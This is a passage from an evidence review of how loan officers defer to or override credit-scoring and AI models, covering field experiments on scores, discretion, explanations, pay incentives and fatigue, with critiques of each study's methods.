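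An earlier version of the paper, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (2013), attributes the extra effort and output to applications that were hard to evaluate. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (2014) reports that the committees resolved more of these cases, which could reduce managers' workload.

The committee evaluated some applications without a score but knew that one would become available afterwards. Its output rose almost as much as when it had the score from the start, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. Because the members had not seen the score, they could not have been copying it. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave them a stronger incentive to use information they already had. This is likely because a manager can compare the committee's judgement with the score, which makes careless work easier to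 notice.

This seems to contradict the idea that scrutiny makes people defer, but the difference may be due to timing. An analyst who sees the score first can avoid blame by agreeing with it. A committee that must decide before seeing the score doesn't have that option, so it can protect itself only by evaluating the application well.

The trial also shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. If committees' decisions move closer to a model's recommendations after a bank introduces a score, some members may be copying the model, but others may be reading files more carefully, which would also bring them closer to an accurate model. The Colombian trial measured effort, output and profit, but it did not test what committees do when a score is wrong, so some members could have deferred too much despite the improvement.

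The most direct sign of excessive deference in lending comes from a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This suggests that they had been questioning the AI too little. But the encouragement may also have made them work harder on each file, as the expected score did in Colombia, and that could improve decisions even among officers who had trusted the AI too little.

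### How lay people respond to a displayed probability

Experiments with lay people are useful for studying how the presentation of a score affects behaviour, but are poor evidence of how often loan officers defer. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 175 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play loan officers. Each worker read about 20 loans and rated how likely they were to approve each one from 1 to 5. They then saw a model's repayment probability, could revise their rating, and learned whether the borrower had repaid. They earned or lost up to 10 cents per loan.

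The researchers tested whether people would follow the model more closely if its probabilities were better calibrated. Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6, but the correlation between the model's probabilities and people's ratings did not improve. This is not very surprising, since the original probabilities were only modestly wrong and a five-point scale leaves little room to react to small corrections.

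A different change did make people follow the model more. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, holds that they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers set γ at 0.71, a value from an international survey. At that value, a stated probability of 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore exaggerated the probabilities they showed, so that a true 80% appeared as more than 90%. Predictions correlated more strongly with ratings under the exaggerated probabilities than under either the original or the calibrated ones.

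Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed a model, not whether they made better decisions. Their correction also gives reviewers a false number. Dreyfuss and Hoong's signal is less informative than the exact figure, but it is true. If a bank showed its analysts exaggerated probabilities, they would start from the wrong odds when combining the model's PD with private evidence.

People's reported trust hardly changed, even when their behaviour did. Asking reviewers whether they trust a model may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it.

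One group received probabilities unrelated to the outcomes they saw. These participants trusted the model least and followed it significantly less than people who saw similar probabilities with genuine outcomes. Even lay people noticed a useless model within 20 loans. But they saw each result immediately, while a loan officer may wait years to see a default.

Several years earlier, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had studied simulated loan decisions by lay participants. Their experiments are more useful as background than as current evidence about professionals, but they raised a concern that accuracy tests can miss. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Green and Chen's 2021 study as evidence that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. This can undermine a policy's goals even when predictions become more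 accurate. For example, a public loan programme might accept extra risk to help poor households repair their homes. If its staff start rejecting these households because a PD is now the most prominent item on the screen, they are deferring too much to the score, even if every PD is correct.

### Experts whom the score hardly moved

Lee and colleagues tested deference among professionals doing their normal work, though in university admissions rather than lending. During the 2021–22 cycle, a highly selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants. The score estimated each applicant's chance of admission based on the university's past decisions.

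The researchers trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years'. The models were otherwise identical and about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. This let the researchers vary the score without knowingly giving anyone a worse model.

When the two models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose higher score was displayed and about 4.0% of those whose lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Displaying the higher score therefore did little or nothing to help applicants. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but strong applicants had both high scores and good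 chances of admission, so the rise is not evidence that the officers relied heavily on the score.

The result rules out large effects more convincingly than moderate ones. The data are compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. When the two scores differed, the average gap was also only about two points on the ten-point scale. Lee and colleagues add that the officers may have ignored the score, or used it but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

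Workers who screen calls to a child welfare hotline also showed limited deference. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova in which these workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is close to an ideal test of deference, because the advice was wrong and the workers were professionals handling real cases. But Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

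### Does the admissions result carry over to lending?

The comparison with admissions officers probably holds best for large business loans. A credit manager who reads a firm's accounts, meets its owners and writes a justification does similar work. Both have information the model did not use, and both expect to exercise judgement.

Consumer lending resembles the admissions case less closely. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, and it admitted or rejected no one on the score alone. In lending, a small change in the score can turn a recommendation to approve into one to reject, and a reviewer who departs from the recommendation may have to explain why. Admissions officers also had essays and recommendation letters, while a consumer loan analyst often sees little beyond the data that went into the score.

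The scores also predicted different things. The university's model predicted the institution's own past choices, and an experienced officer could reasonably feel able to make such choices without it. A credit model predicts repayment, which the reviewer cannot observe when deciding, so a loan officer has better reason to use the score. If the score had no influence on loan decisions, that would be a bad sign for the lender, unless the officers' own information was so good that the score added nothing.

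A lender with two equally accurate scorecards could run a similar experiment by randomly choosing which scorecard's PD the analyst sees. The most informative applicants would be those whom one scorecard would approve and the other reject, because the choice of scorecard would determine the recommendation. If analysts almost always followed whichever recommendation they saw, even when the file contained strong evidence for one decision, they would be deferring too much.

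## Do overrides improve lending decisions?

An override improves a loan decision only if it leads to a better result than the model's recommendation would have. Few studies test this directly. Some of the largest compare a model alone with people alone. This shows which makes better decisions overall, but not whether people could correct the model's mistakes.

### Models and people working separately

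Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015, when it had no scoring model. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so loan officers mainly decided whether to lend and how much. The lender's computer system assigned applicants to officers at random, so no officer systematically got easier borrowers.

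Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the recorded facts about each borrower, then tested it on loans not used in training. For each month, Liu took the loan sizes that officers had approved and reassigned the largest ones to the borrowers with the best predicted repayment. Estimated profit rose from 15.6% of the amount lent to 21.5%. Nobody received the reassigned loans, so the 21.5% depends on an estimate of how borrowers would have repaid a different amount. The test also covers only borrowers the officers had approved, so it doesn't show how well the model would screen all applicants.

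The officers' main weakness was how they used the recorded facts. In the model, 147 variables helped predict repayment, but each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56 of them. Officers also overreacted to striking bad figures, such as a large drop in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Experience didn't correct this and may have made it worse.

The result depended heavily on the type of model. With a simple linear regression, Liu estimated a profit of 13.5%, lower than the officers achieved. BaFin and HIIG found that many German lenders rely on simple statistical models or fixed rules. A well-built scorecard may outperform Liu's regression, but the 21.5% figure is still a poor guide to how these lenders' models would compare with their staff.

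*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studies a large American car lender that randomly assigned about two million applications to either an automated system or human underwriters, and made about 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, a reduction of 6.8%. This was a risky market, since those two figures imply that almost a quarter of the human underwriters' loans defaulted.

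Part of the extra profit came from the machine's interest rates, which were 0.44 points higher on average. The results are also per loan, and a lender that charges more may win fewer customers, so its total profit won't necessarily rise.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the machine on riskier and more complex ones. This counts against the common policy of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to staff. However, Jansen and colleagues defined a complex loan as one whose default was hard to predict from the data, which is different from a loan about which the underwriter has information that isn't in the data.

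The underwriters' desire to win customers may also have hurt their results. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value. Because lenders compete for these loans, underwriters had a reason to keep them just under that limit. Among loans just under the limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for those made by the machine than for those made by underwriters.

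Automated lending decisions can become worse than human ones when the economy changes suddenly. Some American car lenders automate many more decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared borrowers just above and just below those scores. Automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the automated loans did worse after it began.

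Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei argues that they could allow for things the models missed, such as likely layoffs and credit scores that payment relief had inflated. But a lender can reduce defaults by lending less, so the lower default rate on their loans doesn't prove that their decisions were more profitable. Khoei also acknowledges that rising interest rates on the automated loans may explain some of the extra defaults.

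### Why people can improve a model that beats them

Suppose a model and a loan officer separately assess the same 1,000 applications, and every correct decision is worth the same amount.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 130 | 850 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The model is clearly better, but the officer correctly judges 60 applications that the model gets wrong. These are hard to find among the 190 on which the two disagree.

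Suppose the officer has solid evidence in 50 of those disagreements and is right in 35. Overriding the model in just those 50 cases fixes 35 mistakes and creates 15, so the number of correct decisions rises from 850 to 870. If the officer also overrides the model in the other 140 cases and is right in only 25, the total falls to 780, which is 70 fewer than with no overrides.

This example treats all mistakes as equally costly. When a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, the bank has to judge each override against the break-even probability of default instead.

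Liu's data suggest that loan officers know things that a model doesn't. Officers could look at photographs of the business and telephone the owner, relatives or colleagues. To measure what they learned, Liu modeled each officer's habits separately, predicting the officer's loan sizes from the recorded facts. The differences between actual and predicted loan sizes reflected this soft information, plus noise such as the officer's mood. Loans that were larger than predicted tended to be more profitable, so the differences were not all noise.

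The same officers were therefore good at finding new facts but poor at using recorded ones. If they replaced a model's recommendation with their own overall judgement, the decision would benefit from the new facts but suffer from their poor use of the recorded ones. It would be better to adjust the recommendation only for what the phone call revealed, as Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed for forecasts.

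Striking figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow, led these officers to overestimate the risk but also to look for an explanation. They spent 13% more time on borrowers with such figures, and the soft information they gathered was more predictive than usual. In the published version, Liu (2022) describes the figures as "red flags" that guide officers' limited attention.

Liu also tried to combine the two kinds of skill by training a model only on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information. This model outperformed both the officers and the original model. The result supports the idea that human knowledge can improve a model, although the officers weren't overriding recommendations.

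### A slider for trade creditors

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effect of giving people more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. The study used Credit2B, a platform for trade creditors, firms that let business customers pay for goods later. The average creditor had thousands of customers. Credit2B used a neural network to score each customer's chance of paying on time and to recommend a credit line, the maximum amount the customer could owe.

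At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of 428 creditors a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line. The instructions encouraged them to use it when they had private information about a customer. The other half saw only the recommendation.

The control group could still depart from the model, so the trial compared more discretion with less and did not test the model alone. Before the trial, the amount a creditor actually lent differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average. The slider made departures easier because many creditors needed a Credit2B report to get credit approved within their own firm, and the slider changed the figure in that report.

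After the slider appeared, the gap between actual and recommended credit grew 18 percentage points more among creditors who had it than among those who didn't. For a recommended line of $100,000, the average gap, up or down, grew by about an extra $18,000. Costello and colleagues call this an 18% larger increase, which readers could easily mistake for the share of recommendations that creditors overrode.

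Creditors with the slider didn't lend more in total than the control group. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, apparently moving credit towards customers they thought the model had undervalued.

Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among these creditors than in the control group. A "default" here meant a bill up to 30 days late, which is much milder than a default on a bank loan. The chance that a bill would go to a debt collector also fell more.

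The improvement came mainly from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, creditors with the slider did no better than the control group. This is surprising because banking research had generally assumed that personal knowledge of a borrower is useful for small private firms in general. Costello and colleagues suggest that other sources now give models enough information about the more visible ones.

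Some of the creditors' notes contain information that a model might miss. According to one note, a customer promised to pay the supplier eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. A creditor who has dealt with the customer for years may learn something from such a promise, even though it may be worthless from a stranger.

The slider had the opposite effect on customers with an above-average number of suppliers competing to give them credit. Their payments and credit scores worsened relative to those of such customers in the control group. Yet creditors with the slider had a 68% larger rise in sales orders. Costello and colleagues think these creditors knowingly took more risk to win business. If so, some overrides that looked like mistakes may have been profitable, because the model predicted late payment and did not include future sales.

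The evidence for this trade-off between risk and sales is incomplete. The order data covered each creditor as a whole, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from the customers who paid late. They also included customers' projections of future orders. A 68% difference is remarkably large for a change that left total credit about the same, and actual sales figures would be more convincing.

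The trial has other limits. Credit2B didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They hadn't registered their subgroup comparisons in advance. A later automated search picked out similar firms, but it looked for where creditors departed most from the model, not where departures improved results. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Two months is too short to learn whether most late customers eventually paid.

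### Catching the model's mistakes

Reviewers can also help by noticing that a model has gone wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports the field experiment that Tian Lu described to ASU News. People evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and they either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, by amounts that varied across the four conditions.

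Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. People were most likely to make a useful correction when they noticed that the algorithm's stated reasons appeared inconsistent, which the researchers call "algorithm self-contradiction". For example, a model might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a long, steady career and a clean repayment record as its main reasons. The recommendation could still be right, because a model can combine facts in ways that a short list of reasons doesn't capture, but reviewers can use the mismatch to decide which files to check.

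Disagreement had a nonlinear effect, as in the example of the 1,000 applications. Well-chosen overrides improved decisions, but excessive overriding made them worse. Differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not make their joint decisions more valuable.

Showing the rationale did not greatly increase the number of overrides, but it made them more selective. The joint decisions led to fewer rejections of good applicants, with no significant increase in approvals that ended in default. The useful overrides therefore seem to have been mainly low-side, meaning approvals of applicants the model recommended rejecting. Any count of wrongful rejections depends on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which lenders seldom know.

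According to Lu's account, the researchers "encouraged" evaluators to question the algorithm by changing what the evaluators could see. The results are therefore better evidence for showing reviewers a model's reasons than for telling them to be more sceptical.

In a related experiment, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied how much information evaluators received and whether they saw the machine's explanations. The partner was a microlending platform in China, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025). Evaluators reduced defaults below the machine-only level when they had both extensive information and explanations, but not when they had only one of the two.

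Lu and Zhang found that having both the machine's explanation and the rest of the applicant's file made evaluators reconsider the case. They connected facts they had just noticed with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections corrected the machine's mistakes. For instance, an explanation might draw attention to a jump in an applicant's spending, and the evaluator might then notice a recent business purchase in the file that accounts for it. The evaluator may not know where to look without the explanation, and has little to check it against without the rest of the file.

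This may help explain why Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, who saw few facts and no explanation of the model's predictions, added nothing to those predictions. The two microloan experiments are not fully independent evidence, though, because Lu and Zhang worked on both.

### Did LendingClub's reviewers see hidden risk?

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) make the stronger claim in *Second Opinions* that reviewers can improve on a model by interpreting the same facts differently. They studied loans from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, a large American peer-to-peer lending platform, where staff verified some borrowers after an algorithm had assessed them. They compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the extra interest helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate.

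The higher rates can be attributed to verification only if LendingClub chose whom to verify more or less at random. *Second Opinions* describes the selection as random in its abstract, but its conference poster says that the platform "also" chose some borrowers at random when it did not need to review them. This implies that it verified other borrowers for a reason.

If an applicant's stated income seems too high for the job and LendingClub asks for proof, that applicant may be riskier than someone who states the same income but has a job that makes it plausible. Matching the two on their credit profiles doesn't remove that difference. Comparing checked and unchecked borrowers is convincing only if the researchers can isolate the borrowers LendingClub chose to check at random, or can match borrowers on everything that could trigger a check.

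The same problem makes it unclear whether people set the higher rates for verified borrowers. LendingClub's algorithm might have set them if it used information that the researchers did not match on and that also made verification more likely.

Higher rates could also cause defaults by making loans harder to repay. On a three-year loan of $15,000, raising the rate from 12% to 15% increases the monthly payment from $498 to $520. Reviewers who raised rates for no good reason might appear to have predicted defaults they had helped to cause.

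Woo and colleagues used a funding shock that hit LendingClub in 2016 to separate these explanations, because they needed a change in interest rates that was unrelated to any particular borrower's risk. If defaults hardly respond to such a change, higher payments can't explain much of the link between reviewers' adjustments and defaults. They concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected risk that the algorithm had missed.

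This method depends on the demanding assumption that the shock affected defaults only through interest rates. A platform that is short of funds may change its lending standards, and safer borrowers may go elsewhere when rates rise. Either change would affect the default rate even if higher payments had no effect. The hidden-risk explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

A better prediction also doesn't guarantee a better lending decision. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have raised rates partly out of caution. A reviewer who correctly detects slightly higher risk but raises the rate too much could drive away a profitable customer.

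### A bank trial without results

A trial registered as *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) could provide more direct evidence. The plan was to study 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers would work without AI, and the rest would use one of two versions of an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending. The researchers planned to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision, so they could identify cases in which an officer rejected the AI's advice and, for approved loans, see what happened next.

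The intervention was due to end on September 30, 2026, but the trial as a whole runs until September 2027. The registry entry lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results. Repayment of loans made in the last months of the intervention won't show much about the officers' decisions until some time has passed.

### When overrides help

The most consistent finding is that reviewers need useful information that the model has missed or misused. It might come from a phone call to a business owner, or from an explanation that doesn't fit the file. A loan's difficulty alone is not a good reason to involve a person. The car underwriters did worst on the loans that were hardest to predict, which Jansen and colleagues attribute partly to people's limited ability to analyse complex problems.

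The cases in which people have an advantage can change. By 2018, the trade-credit model performed as well as people on private firms with a social media presence. If a bank gives its model the letters and interview notes that only analysts now read, some of the analysts' advantage will disappear. A shock such as the pandemic may restore it until the bank updates the model.

Overrides also need to be selective. A bank that rewards staff for disagreeing with the model could easily get more overrides and worse loans. It would do better to show reviewers enough of the model's reasoning for them to find its errors.

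Finally, the reviewer must pursue the lender's goals. A supplier may accept some late payments in return for more sales, but a car lender probably doesn't want its underwriters to win customers by adjusting risky loans to fit under a limit. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that officers at a Chinese small-business lender added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when they had conflicting incentives, distrusted algorithms or were mentally tired.

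## How do pay, pressure and fatigue change the quality of overrides?

A reviewer with useful information can still make a bad override to meet a target, help a friend or get through a queue. Chen and colleagues measured several of these influences at the small-business lender they studied in Zhejiang province. Its officers made all lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them all from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back because a new 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers, and because it wanted to reach businesses for which soft information might matter more.

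Under the new system, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or rejection. It also proposes a loan amount, interest rate and term, even when it recommends rejection. The company randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who helped prepare the application. The loan officer then makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

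The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers approved an average of CNY 161,846 at 14.5% interest, while the AI had proposed CNY 126,947 at 18.2%. Average profit was CNY 13,153 under the officers' decisions and an estimated CNY 12,109 under the AI's terms. However, the officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans, and the worst losses were about twice as large as the best gains.

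### What made officers' changes better or worse

To compare loans of different sizes, Chen and colleagues divided the officer's extra profit over the AI by the amount borrowed. This added value averaged 0.21%, or CNY 210 on a loan of CNY 100,000. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower it was under various conditions.

| Condition | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
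|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Officer asks for data the AI already had | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
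| Officer approves the loan in a busy hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The soft information was often specific. One officer explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. An AI that has only the debt figures can't distinguish this borrower from one whose firm is failing. Another officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business.

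Shared origins had the opposite effect. Officers' changes did worse when the borrower came from their home province, probably because the officers were too lenient, even though they might be expected to know more about these borrowers. Officers also did worse, by 0.60 points, when the customer officer worked in a remote province. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they aren't misrepresenting applicants, and they may visit less often when the journey is long.

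The company encourages officers to compete, using a large screen in the meeting room that shows how many loans each has approved. Chen and colleagues counted officers as under pressure when they had approved fewer loans so far that day than was typical by the same time in the previous week. The estimates imply that officers added about 0.5 points when they were keeping up and lost about 0.2 points when they were behind.

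Together, these influences explain only about 3% of the variation in added value between loans. A lender can use them to decide how to manage officers, but not to identify which individual overrides were mistakes.

### When loan quality began to count

Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, who tended to focus on the number of loans they approved. From July 1, it gave equal weight to the number of loans and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

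Officers then used soft information more profitably. The gain from notes about family support rose from 0.20 points to 0.79, and the loss associated with a shared home province fell from 1.57 to 0.31. Officers now had a reason to check whether the family would really help and to be less generous to borrowers from their own province.

The loss from falling behind colleagues grew, perhaps because the screen still showed how many loans officers had approved while each loan now needed more care. Busy hours, which had made no difference earlier in the year, now reduced added value by 0.60 points.

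The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the loan officers' department from the one that sought new applications, which could also have reduced pressure to approve weak borrowers. The study also left out loans with drawings that had not yet matured. This probably removed more loans from the second half of the year, so the two halves may contain different kinds of borrower.

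### How much did the officers really add?

The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of the approved loans in the study, or about 11,300 loans. The low-side override rate is instead the share of the AI's recommended rejections that officers approved. It is unknown because privacy law prevents the company from keeping records of applicants it turned down. If officers had agreed with the AI on another 11,300 rejections, the rate would be 50%, and if they had agreed on 100,000, it would be about 10%.

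The estimate of the AI's profit is a more serious problem. Nobody borrowed on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to work out what would have happened. Borrowers draw money as they need it, up to a credit limit, and the researchers assumed that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much.

The paper's worked example shows how much depends on this. The AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company made CNY 5,933. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the calculation assumes that the borrower would have drawn only CNY 50,000 on the AI's terms, for a profit of CNY 3,491. The officer therefore appears to have added CNY 2,442.

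But the AI's limit would have covered everything the borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn the same CNY 100,000 at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about CNY 6,980, and the officer's changes would have cost the company more than CNY 1,000.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more. Higher limits may encourage borrowing, or officers may give higher limits to businesses that need more money. When they instead assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it, most of the effects shrank. Shared origins, remote customer officers and pressure to catch up still clearly reduced added value, but only two of the five measures of soft information still had a clear benefit. They don't report how this assumption changes the average gain of CNY 1,044, which could well disappear.

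The calculation also favours officers who lend more because it assumes that default risk is similar under the AI's terms and the officer's, as Chen and colleagues state in slides from May 2026. A business that struggles to repay CNY 200,000 might manage CNY 100,000, so the AI's smaller loans could have had fewer defaults. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only loans that had not defaulted, but this leaves out the loans on which a higher limit may have done harm.

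The bias from defaults may be modest at this company. About 16% of the loans were at some point more than ten days late, which the company counts as default, but it nearly always recovered the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. The profit figure excludes the cost of collection. A lender that loses most of the amount lent when a borrower defaults would need a much better estimate of how loan size affects risk.

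The officers' limits were 27% higher than the AI's on average, but their profit was only 8.6% higher. They earned about CNY 8.1 for every CNY 100 of credit they approved, compared with CNY 9.5 under the AI's terms. The larger loans may have been worthwhile if the company had spare funds, but it would have earned more by following the AI if it could have lent the extra money to other borrowers on the AI's terms.

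For the loans that the AI recommended rejecting, the calculation assumes that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but it uses the actual borrower's repayments, scaled to the AI's proposed amount. So it doesn't compare lending with refusing, and it provides little evidence about whether the officers were right to approve those borrowers.

### Was it algorithm aversion?

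Chen and colleagues attribute some of the losses to algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that long experience gave officers better judgement than the model. But they did not directly measure how officers viewed the AI.

One of their two indicators is whether an officer asked for documents, such as bank statements, that the AI had already processed. An officer might do this out of distrust of the AI, or because they suspect that a customer officer submitted false figures, which is a sensible reason to check the originals. Officers made these requests less often when they had soft information such as a referral. After the researchers controlled for all the other influences, the requests no longer had a statistically significant effect.

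The other indicator is whether the borrower had loans from other lenders. Added value was 1.47 points lower on loans to borrowers who did, the largest effect in the study. The researchers reason that the AI is better at complicated cases, so officers who change its terms are failing to recognise its advantage. But a borrower with other lenders can bargain for a lower rate, and an officer may cut the rate to win the business, as the car underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' study seem to have done.

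Both effects grew after July 2024, and Chen and colleagues conclude that officers relied less on the AI once defaults affected their pay. The theory of blame predicts the opposite, since following the recommendation should feel safer when defaults are costly. A simpler explanation is that officers who fear defaults may approve smaller loans for borrowers who already owe money elsewhere. Because the study assumes that loan size doesn't affect default risk, it counts this caution as lost profit even if it prevents a default.

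### Paying officers for volume

A large American bank made the opposite change to its officers' pay. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied more than 30,000 small-business applications to its New England division in 2004 and 2005. All the officers had received fixed salaries. In 2005, the bank cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus based on the dollar value of their loans (50%), the number of loans (25%) and the speed of their decisions (25%). The other officers stayed on fixed salaries and served as a comparison group.

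An earlier merger had left the bank with two computer systems for personnel records, and it chose the officers whose records were on one of them. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004.

Managers wanted the bonus to encourage officers to find new customers. The officers didn't bring in more applications or better ones, but they made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They approved more than the customer had asked for on 17% of their loans, compared with about 3% in the other group. The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 4.3%.

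The additional loans had similar credit scores and interest rates to the others, so they looked as safe on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information. An officer's own risk rating of the applicant, which partly reflected the interview, had about a third of its former influence on approvals, while outside credit scores had almost twice their former influence. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), instead stressed that officers had gained influence over approvals. The two accounts are compatible if officers used that influence to get loans approved despite their own doubts.

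The result matters for lenders that combine models with human judgement, even though the officers in this study were not overriding a displayed recommendation. An officer who ignores bad news from an interview will agree more often with a favourable score, so a volume bonus could both reduce high-side overrides and make loans worse.

The bonus also made default harder to predict. Agarwal and Ben-David built a statistical model from the 2004 loans and found that in 2005 it still predicted defaults for officers on fixed salaries, but not for those on bonuses. The officers on bonuses had undermined the model by changing the kinds of loans they made. It failed mainly on unusually large loans and loans for more than the customer had requested, both of which were rare in the 2004 data.

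Loans for more than the customer requested were also more likely to default, by 2.8 percentage points among officers on fixed salaries and 4.6 among those on bonuses. Loan size may not have caused the whole increase, because officers chose which customers to offer extra money. Still, the increase makes Chen and colleagues' assumption about default risk look optimistic.

The bank had tried to protect quality by excluding officers from the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. That didn't prevent the rise in defaults, probably because a file can meet every written standard while leaving out the officer's doubts. The bank ended the scheme in early 2006, after its risk managers noticed the higher default rate.

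### Fatigue and haste

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 credit decisions that 30 officers at a large bank made in March 2016. Business customers had asked to change the terms of existing loans they were having trouble repaying, though the paper calls these requests loan applications. An algorithm had already handled the simpler requests, and the officers decided the rest themselves rather than accepting or overriding a model's recommendation.

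The officers handled an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40% of them. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m. It recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. Baer and Schnall attribute this to decision fatigue, in which tired people choose whatever takes the least effort, in this case rejection.

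The pattern is fairly convincing. An electronic system distributed the requests, so officers couldn't save the difficult ones for midday, and requests decided at midday were no less likely to be repaid once the researchers accounted for their recorded characteristics. But the bank didn't record when officers took breaks, so the study can't show that rest caused the afternoon recovery.

The estimated cost is less certain. Baer and Schnall calculated that officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided them all as they did before 11 a.m. They estimated that 32 more customers would have repaid as a result, bringing in an extra $509,023 in one month. This assumes that approval itself explains the whole difference in repayment between approved and rejected customers with similar records. If officers noticed signs of reliability that were not in the data, the approved customers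 would have repaid more often anyway, and fatigue would have cost less than estimated.

Accepting a model's recommendation is usually easier than overriding it, so fatigue could make reviewers override less often, even when they should. It could instead leave the number of overrides unchanged but make reviewers decide them less carefully.

Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that officers added about 0.27 points outside busy hours and almost nothing during them. Busy officers may have simply accepted the AI's terms, or their good and bad changes may have cancelled out, and the results don't settle which. The busy hours were 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m., and officers started work at eight. Baer and Schnall treated the time before 11 a.m. as the period when officers were freshest, so at least the morning result in China looks more like haste than exhaustion. A short break would do little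 for an officer rushing because of a queue or a scoreboard.

### Changing the facts until the model agrees

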